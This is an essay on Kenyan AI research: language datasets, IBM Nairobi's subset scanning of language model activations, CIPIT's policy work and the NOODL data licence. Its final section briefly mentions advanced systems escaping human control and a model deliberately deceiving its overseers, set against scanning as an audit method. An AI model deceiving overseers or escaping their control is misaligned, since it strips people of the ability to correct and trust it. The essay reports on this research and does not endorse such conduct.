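Siminyu, who comes from the Luhya community of western Kenya, joined Masakhane in 2019. She co-organised a Nairobi group for women in machine learning and coordinated Artificial Intelligence for Development, a network of African researchers. That November she launched a challenge inviting people to submit new African-language datasets. She saw language as a starting point for work on farming, climate and health, and added, "I think the road is long." She later worked on a Swahili speech dataset at the Mozilla Foundation, intended for transcription in farming and finance, and sat on an African Union committee drafting a continental AI strategy, according to MIT Technology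 Review's *Kathleen Siminyu*.

Freshia Sackey of Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology and Ghollah Kioko of the logistics firm Lori Systems also co-wrote the 2020 translation study. More recently, the Kenyan researcher Everlyn Chimoto won the Indaba's 2026 prize for a doctoral thesis. Part of the thesis matches sentences in Marama, a Luhya dialect, with their translations. Another part presents a method for discarding the less useful half of a training set while keeping 92 per cent of the performance, according to the Indaba's award citation. Such a method is useful to researchers who can't afford much computing.

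Lilian Wanzare works at Maseno University in western Kenya, which is a better place than Nairobi for work on Dholuo and Luhya because most of the speakers live nearby. With colleagues there, at the University of Nairobi and at Africa Nazarene University, she built a collection of text and speech. *Kencorpus* (Wanjawa, Wanzare and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection in unusually frank detail.

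The team hired three research assistants for each language, all native speakers. They ran story-writing competitions in schools, recorded people in their communities, and persuaded publishers and local-language broadcasters to provide books, news scripts and audio. The team scanned about 3,000 handwritten manuscripts, mostly school compositions, and tried several programs for turning the images into text. The free converter in Google Docs worked best. Younger children had written in pencil, which was too faint for the software, but the team discovered this only after collection had ended. It recommends that future projects bring pens. Eighteen native speakers cleaned the texts, swapping files each week to catch one another's mistakes, and a linguist checked samples.

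| Language | Words of text | Hours of speech | Labels and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.98 million | 19 | 7,537 questions with answers |
| Dholuo | 1.35 million | 99 | 50,000 words tagged; 1,500 sentences put into Swahili |
| Luhya (three dialects) | 2.27 million | 58 | 93,000 words tagged; 11,900 sentences put into Swahili |

Tagging a word means marking it as a noun, a verb or one of ten other types. At least two assistants worked on each Dholuo text, and the lead linguist settled their disagreements. The linguists had wanted extra tags for features of particular languages, but no extra tag suited every language, so they used only the twelve universal ones.

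The team then built two test systems for Swahili. One turned speech into text with a word error rate of 18.87 per cent, so it got nearly one word in five wrong. It used about 27 hours of transcribed recordings, which *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024) lists separately as KenSpeech. Only 26 people, 19 of them women, recorded the speech, so the system may well do worse on new speakers.

The other task was answering questions about a story. A neural network trained and tested on 500 questions scored an F1 of 59.4 per cent, while an older technique got 80 per cent of answers exactly right. The older technique uses the word tags to split a sentence such as *Amina anauza mahindi* ("Amina sells maize") into subject, verb and object, stores the three as linked facts, and looks up whichever one the question leaves out. Its lead is probably real, because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers and exact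 match does not. Wanjawa and colleagues attribute the lead to the shortage of training data, which hurts a neural network but not a lookup method.

These scores are now out of date, because a developer in 2026 would start from a large model that has already learned from many languages, as Microsoft's laboratory did for Paza. The data has remained more useful, and collection in Kenya has continued with newer recordings such as African Next Voices Kenya. Masakhane's members have also labelled the names of people, places and organisations in ten African languages, including Swahili and Dholuo, in a dataset called MasakhaNER.

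African ownership doesn't guarantee that a collection reflects how people in Nairobi speak, though. The Kencorpus team aimed at Standard Swahili and listed code-switching as a kind of "noise" to deal with in cleaning. Publishers and broadcasters supplied 88 per cent of the words, and the researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the rest. They had good reason to, since a spelling checker has to learn from correct spelling. But the WhatsApp messages that Microsoft's researchers studied would be more useful for teaching a machine to understand *nitakucall*.

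### Who pays for independence

A grant from the Lacuna Fund paid for Kencorpus. The fund's money comes from the Rockefeller Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Masakhane has some of the same funders. Ars Electronica's *Masakhane* lists Lacuna grants for several datasets, support from the German development agency GIZ, and funding from Google for question-answering data in ten African languages. Google also paid for internships, gave computing credits, and offered free processors on Colab, so it contributed to nearly every stage of the work that Masakhane presents as the alternative to research by outsiders.

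Donor funding limits this independence, but I don't think it makes it a fiction. Masakhane's members chose their own languages, voted on their meeting agendas and published the unflattering Dholuo result. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a donor interfered with a finding. Funders exert their power earlier, when they decide which proposals to pay for, for how long, and what the budget will cover. Some of the people the Kencorpus researchers approached expected payment for their stories or recordings, but the budget had no money for it, so the team gave up those sources. The team also complained of short timelines. Even a corpus that belongs entirely to Kenyan universities can therefore have gaps caused by the terms of a grant.

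This arrangement has two advantages over a company laboratory. The money comes from several sources, so no single head office can abruptly end the work, as Microsoft could with its Nairobi engineers. Wanzare also works for a university, which exists to teach and do research whether or not a particular project continues. The Kencorpus data is free for anyone to reuse, which protects it if the grants stop but also lets companies train models on Dholuo stories without paying the schoolchildren who wrote them.

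But volunteering and short grants make a poor career. Masakhane's answer is the African Languages Hub, which has salaried staff and a five-year plan for data, research and applications in more than 50 languages. The Masakhane Research Foundation, whose board Siminyu chairs, backs the Hub, and Chenai Chair, who previously led Mozilla's work on East African languages, runs it. The Hub gives out grants, so an African organisation can now choose between African proposals, which foundations abroad used to do. But the Hub still depends on donors. It lists "compliance with donor requirements" among its finance manager's duties and says its programme manager has run projects for Lacuna and GIZ. Its stated goal, to "empower one billion Africans by 2029", is so broad that donors would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded, and they may lose interest as a result.

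Kenya's government could change this by paying for some of the research, as it once agreed to do with IBM. In 2026 a group of Kenyan researchers also suggested that African governments use Chinese open-source models as the foundation for homegrown systems instead of importing finished technology, according to Njaaga, in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own machines and train it further. This is a strong attraction for a country that can't afford to build a large model from scratch, and no supplier can switch off a copy already on a server in Nairobi.

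Kenya would own only the adaptation, however. A company in China would still have chosen the original training data and could stop releasing new versions at any time, leaving Kenyan engineers to maintain an ageing model. That is a milder dependence than renting a service month by month, and probably one worth accepting. Adapting the model wouldn't replace the work at Maseno, because a model trained on very little Dholuo needs more Dholuo text, and then people who speak the language to correct its output.

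## Three meanings of responsible AI

Suppose a company trains a speech system on recordings of Dholuo speakers and offers it to farmers near Lake Victoria. An IBM researcher in Nairobi would want to test the system for harmful patterns before anyone relied on it. A lawyer at CIPIT would ask who gave permission to record the voices and which regulator would hear a farmer's complaint. The speakers might ask what they get in return for their recordings. All of them could say they want responsible AI, and the company could satisfy any one of them while failing the others.

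### How IBM's researchers scan a model

IBM's Nairobi researchers tend to say "trustworthy" rather than "responsible", and they have tried to measure trustworthiness. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) set out to audit a language model without knowing beforehand what might be wrong with it. They adapted subset scanning, a technique that Cintas and others had already used on images and audio. Their method needs only a collection of text that the auditor considers normal. Auditors often instead collect and label many examples of one fault, such as toxic text, and train a classifier to find more. That approach is expensive, can distress the labellers, and detects only the chosen fault.

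A language model processes a sentence in layers. Each layer contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation. The researchers first run the normal sentences through the model and record the activations in one layer. They then run the test sentences and give every new activation a p-value, which shows how unusual it is for that neuron:

p = (1 + number of normal sentences with an activation at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of normal sentences)

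If nine of 999 normal sentences produced an activation at least as high, p is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01. When the test sentences are normal too, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5 per cent of them fall below 0.05 by chance.

A single small p-value therefore means little. The researchers search for a group of sentences and a group of neurons that have too many small p-values between them, and they score each combination with a statistic called Higher Criticism:

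score = |n − Nα| ÷ √(Nα(1 − α))

Here N is the number of p-values in the combination, α is the cut-off, and n is the number of p-values below it. Ten sentences and ten neurons give 100 p-values. With a cut-off of 0.05, chance alone would put five below it, and a combination with exactly five scores 0. If 20 are below it, the score is 15 ÷ 2.18, or about 6.9. If five of the ten sentences account for 18 of those 20, dropping the other five leaves 50 p-values, of which chance would put 2.5 below the cut-off. The score then rises to about 10.1, so the search favors the narrower combination.

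Nobody could score every combination, since 800 sentences alone form 2^800 groups. The team's algorithm ranks the sentences by their share of small p-values and scores only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. It does the same for the neurons, and repeats the process until the score stops rising. This finds a good combination, though not necessarily the best one. The team tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.5, and also searched for unusually low activations.

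For the main test, the researchers used simple statements such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", which is true, and "Surrey is a city in Kenya", which is false. Each test set had 800 sentences, 80 of them false. They scanned BERT, an early language model from Google, and OPT, a larger one from Facebook. For comparison, they trained a classifier on labelled examples, including 1,739 false sentences.

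| Model and layer | Method | Sentences flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 12 | Scan | 70% | 7% | 47% |
| BERT, layer 12 | Classifier | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Scan | 13% | 45% | 61% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Classifier | 23% | 33% | 74% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Scan | 8% | 69% | 42% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Classifier | 28% | 27% | 75% |

These are averages over ten test sets. Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of about 10 per cent, so neither method did much better than chance on BERT. At OPT's layer 20, the scan flagged about 107 sentences, of which about 48 were false. Rateike and colleagues conclude that scanning performs about as well as the classifier without being trained on false statements. That is impressive, but the comparison favoured the scan, because its normal sentences were about cities, like the test sentences, while the classifier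 was trained on other topics.

An auditor would also have trouble knowing which result to believe. The table gives results for the version that scans for high and low activations separately and pools what it finds. Another version, which looked for both at once, flagged nearly half of the sentences at each OPT layer, with a precision of about 15 per cent. The researchers could tell which version had done better because they had the answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. The team also acknowledges that a scan can't show that a model is free of faults, since a fault may not show up in the activations.

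The scan also detects what is unusual, which isn't necessarily false or harmful. Somebody has to choose which text counts as normal. If an auditor chose Swahili newspapers, a harmless *nitakucall* might look like an anomaly. When the team extended its tests to stereotypes, it used an English dataset and noted that the stereotypes came from American contexts, so running the test in Nairobi doesn't ensure that it reflects Kenyan ones.

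The laboratory has continued this line of work. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for where language models encode "personas", or sets of human characteristics, values and beliefs. They found large differences between personas only in the last third of the layers. Conservatism and liberalism occupied fairly distinct regions there, while moral nihilism and utilitarianism overlapped. IBM Research lists subset scanning of generative models among Cintas's current interests. She also co-wrote a 2024 paper on how diversity of skin tone affects methods that flag unfamiliar images in dermatology. That work is perhaps the easiest to connect with a patient in Nairobi, because a program trained mostly on images of pale skin may flag dark skin as unusual.

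### CIPIT and the rules around the model

CIPIT's researchers start from questions that a scan can't answer, such as whether a lending app that turned down a Kenyan had any right to the data on her phone. *The State of AI in Africa* (2023), a policy brief that draws on the centre's survey of AI across the continent, lists lending apps in Kenya, Ghana and Togo alongside biometric surveillance in Zimbabwe and autonomous weapons in Libya. It then discusses privacy.

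The follow-up study, CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025), covers data, infrastructure and the use of AI in farming, health, law and the arts. Its "Responsible AI" section covers policies, laws and frameworks: the African Union's continental strategy, national strategies and several government declarations. Melissa Omino led the work, with a research fellow, four assistants and three interns. They read government documents, academic papers, development agencies' reports and news coverage, and compared their findings with the situation in 2023. They did not survey or interview a sample of people.

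CIPIT concludes that Africa is moving from consuming AI to creating it, with Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Ghana making notable progress. Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025 based on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Uganda adopted a data-protection law in 2019 but still had no dedicated AI policy. Central Africa lags furthest behind. CIPIT worries most about whether governments will carry out the strategies they have adopted, and it singles out enforcement. Its recommendations, as summarised by iAfrica, include "sovereign and inclusive" data systems, wider AI literacy, and national strategies that match African Union and global standards.

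Desk research suits the legal half of this study, because laws and strategies are written down and can be compared. It is less suited to finding out whether a tool works. CIPIT praises a project that gave farmers in Busia County 19 small weather stations and an app, and cites a web page by the project's organisers, who belong to Strathmore University, as CIPIT does. The project may well be good, but neither the page nor the report is enough to establish how much it raised harvests. The claim about a shift to creation has the same weakness. Kencorpus is evidence for it, but Microsoft's announcement of a $1 billion data centre with the Emirati firm G42, which CIPIT also counts as progress, is better evidence of where foreign companies plan to put their computers.

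The acknowledgements list grant number 110542 but don't name the funder. CIPIT's effect on Kenyan policy is difficult to judge from its own publications, because describing Kenya's strategy doesn't show that CIPIT shaped it, and a government can use a think tank's ideas without crediting it.

The law also leaves gaps. In the test by Microsoft's researchers, GPT-4 misread a Nairobi teenager's insult as neutral advice, an error that probably broke no rule. A company can have every consent form in order and still sell a clinic a system that misunderstands patients. And a regulator who wants to investigate a model needs someone like Rateike to examine its internal workings.

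### A licence for African data

CIPIT's influence is easier to trace in data licensing. Omino and Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) with other researchers in 2024, according to their paper *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025). Okorie was the principal investigator and Omino the co-investigator. They launched the licence that September at a workshop during the Indaba in Dakar, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*.

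Okorie and Omino explain the problem through a story based on conversations with people in the field. Four African researchers spend months building a dataset covering 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a legal tool that gives up all rights, so anyone may use the data for anything. A global technology company soon turns it into a translation product that schools and start-ups in the researchers' own communities can't afford. Everyone had the same right to the data, but only the company had the computers and staff to exploit it quickly.

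The remedy is a single licence with different terms for different users. Everyone must credit the people who made the dataset and share any adapted version under the same licence. Users in developing countries, defined as those the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, pay nothing. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit chosen by the community that supplies the data, such as money, access to computers, or an equal part in building the product. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* adds that a user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, but can regain it by fixing the breach within 30 days. A separate "split sheet" lets contributors record at the outset who did what and what percentage each is due.

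Accounts of the rules on selling products conflict. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries, and CIPIT agrees. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. On the designers' account, a start-up in Kisumu couldn't sell a Dholuo voice assistant to Dholuo speakers. The designers presumably want to spare communities from paying for products built from their own language data. But such a rule would also stop the local firms that the licence should help from selling at home. And if a start-up has to hire a lawyer to find out which account is right, it loses one of the main attractions of a standard licence.

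The first community to adopt the licence was at Maseno University. Lilian Wanzare, one of the creators of Kencorpus, led work there on a Dholuo speech dataset called DhoNam. In workshops, contributors helped design the terms for sharing the data and chose NOODL. The schoolchildren who wrote stories for Kencorpus had no such say, although a few workshops can't represent everyone who speaks Dholuo.

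### Is it still open?

Advocates of open data object that NOODL restricts access to a common resource. Open licences work because anyone can use the data without asking permission. If users have to prove where they live and negotiate a benefit, some will give up, including people outside large companies. CIPIT's summary defines the favoured user as a citizen and resident of a developing country. Under that definition, a Kenyan doctoral student in Germany might have to negotiate for recordings of her own language, and it is unclear whether Microsoft's laboratory in Nairobi would qualify as a favoured user.

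Omino's reply, as Tarkowski quotes it, is that Africans do want to share but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". On this view the extra effort is deliberate, because it obliges a company to deal with people it could otherwise ignore. Tarkowski adds that a rich company's head start can close a market before local developers have raised their first grant, so equal terms don't produce equal chances. Okorie and Omino find a legal parallel in a South African Constitutional Court case about copyright and blind readers, in which the judges held that a rule can be unfair if it ignores how differently it affects people. The parallel is imperfect, because the court was concerned with lifting a burden from disadvantaged people and NOODL places one on those who are better off, but it still counters the idea that fairness always means identical terms.

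The argument about fairness is stronger than the evidence that the licence works. In April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset, and Tarkowski described its benefit-sharing scheme as "not fully developed". Okorie and Omino concede that owners may be unable to trace people who misuse public data, let alone sue them, and they want governments to set and enforce a standard. The World Bank's categories also exempted China, home to some of the largest AI developers, and the licence would allow a five-year grace period even if China moved into the high-income group. Lelapa AI, an African research laboratory, has written a variant called Esethu that favours users in Africa. This removes China's exemption but treats a poor researcher in Bangladesh like a researcher in California.

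Mozilla helped fund the licence and commissioned Tarkowski's largely favourable assessment, so his criticisms deserve more weight than his praise. Meta also helped fund the licence, although it is the sort of company that would owe benefits under it.

Control over data also does not guarantee a good product. The Dholuo speakers who corrected Masakhane's translations had a great deal of say, but the model still translated TED talks badly.

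### Where the groups meet

All three approaches have a place at the Deep Learning Indaba. *Building Africa's AI Future Together* (Afonja, 2025) reports that the 2025 meeting, at the University of Rwanda in Kigali, drew 1,000 people from 43 African countries. Microsoft was a sponsor (Microsoft, 2025). IBM Research Africa invited people to a full-day workshop on trustworthy AI on 21 August, with the theme "Building Public Awareness and Engagement".

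IBM Research's description of the workshop said that AI should be "culturally and ethically relevant", reflect the continent's diverse values and benefit marginalised communities. The Nairobi scanning paper barely touches on these aims. They are close to the language of Okorie and Omino, and suggest that IBM's researchers don't regard a good test score as enough. But the Deep Learning Indaba (2025) programme lists another full-day workshop, "Centring Data in African AI", on the same day, so participants interested in both trust and data had to choose one workshop or split their time.

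The researchers were less divided than the timetable suggests. John Wamburu, who co-wrote the scanning paper at IBM's Nairobi laboratory, helped to organise the trustworthy-AI workshop. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2025* (2025) lists him among the company's participants, along with Aisha Walcott-Bryant, who gave a keynote for IBM in 2019 and was on a 2025 panel about responsible AI. Both appear to have changed employers but stayed in the field. This supports the claim that people can keep using the skills they gain at a company laboratory after they leave, though here another American company gained those skills.

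### Severe risks from advanced AI

Researchers elsewhere often use "AI safety" to refer to the danger that very capable systems will escape human control or help people cause mass casualties. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) defines it more widely, to include existential risks as well as ethical, social, economic and environmental harms from the most advanced systems. Some of the work in Nairobi already bears on safety by this definition, but the paper found that Africa had no dedicated AI safety research and policy centre in August 2025.

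IBM's scanning comes closest to technical research on severe risks because it doesn't need examples of a fault to detect it. That would help an auditor who doesn't know what hidden faults a dangerous model might have. But Rateike's team tested for false statements about cities, toxic language and stereotypes, which are much simpler targets than a model that deliberately deceives its overseers. CIPIT's brief mentions autonomous weapons, but its account of responsible AI centres on privacy, policy and enforcement, and NOODL deals with who gains from data. Individual researchers in these groups may be studying more extreme dangers under other headings.

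There is a good case for their emphasis. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) cites electoral disinformation, biased algorithms, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs as harms already emerging in Africa, and a Kenyan centre with a small staff can do something about them. But it also argues that weak regulators and little influence in global negotiations make it especially risky for African governments to adopt AI faster than they learn to govern it. Kenyans will be exposed to the failures of the most powerful models whether or not anyone in Nairobi studies them. Local researchers could scan OPT because Facebook had released the model itself, but they would need the developer's permission to scan a closed model.
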